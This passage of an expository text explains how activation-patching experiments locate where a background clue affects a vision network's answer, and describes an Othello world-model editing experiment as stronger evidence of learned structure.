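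Tests inside the network can show where a clue has its effect. Wang and Lu's preprint *Inference Dynamics* runs a network once on a picture and once on a copy with the clue removed. At a chosen layer, they take the internal features at the clue's location from the second run and put them into the first, then let the network finish. If $z$ is the score of the original answer, $z_{\text{removed}}$ its score without the clue, and $z_l$ its score after the exchange at layer $l$, the withdrawable share of the clue's influence is

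$$W_l=\frac{z-z_l}{z-z_{\text{removed}}}.$$

If the score is 10 with the background, 6 without it, and 7 after the exchange, $W_l$ is three quarters. Wang and Lu found that this share usually collapsed partway through the network, at a median of 57% to 66% of its depth. The clue's influence had begun to spread to features at other locations before the collapse. Correcting the features before the collapse raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 9 points more than correcting them afterwards.

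Some of the collapse follows from the design of the networks. A vision transformer commonly computes its answer from one global set of features that belongs to no location, and Wang and Lu's exchange does not change that set, so by the last layer, exchanging features at the background's location can no longer affect the answer. The measurements are useful for deciding where to correct a network, but they trace the influence of one clue on one answer and do not show whether the network represents any relation between animals and scenes.

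A board-game experiment that Richens and Everitt describe comes closer to that kind of evidence. Researchers trained a language model to predict legal moves in Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they edited this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the edited board, even for positions outside the training distribution. A comparable test for photographs would need a model that classifies the scene and the light as well as the animal. A researcher would find the model's internal representation of the scene and change it from grass to snow. If the model had learned the relevant structure, its outputs for the ground and the light should change to fit the snow, and it should still classify a clearly visible cow as a cow.
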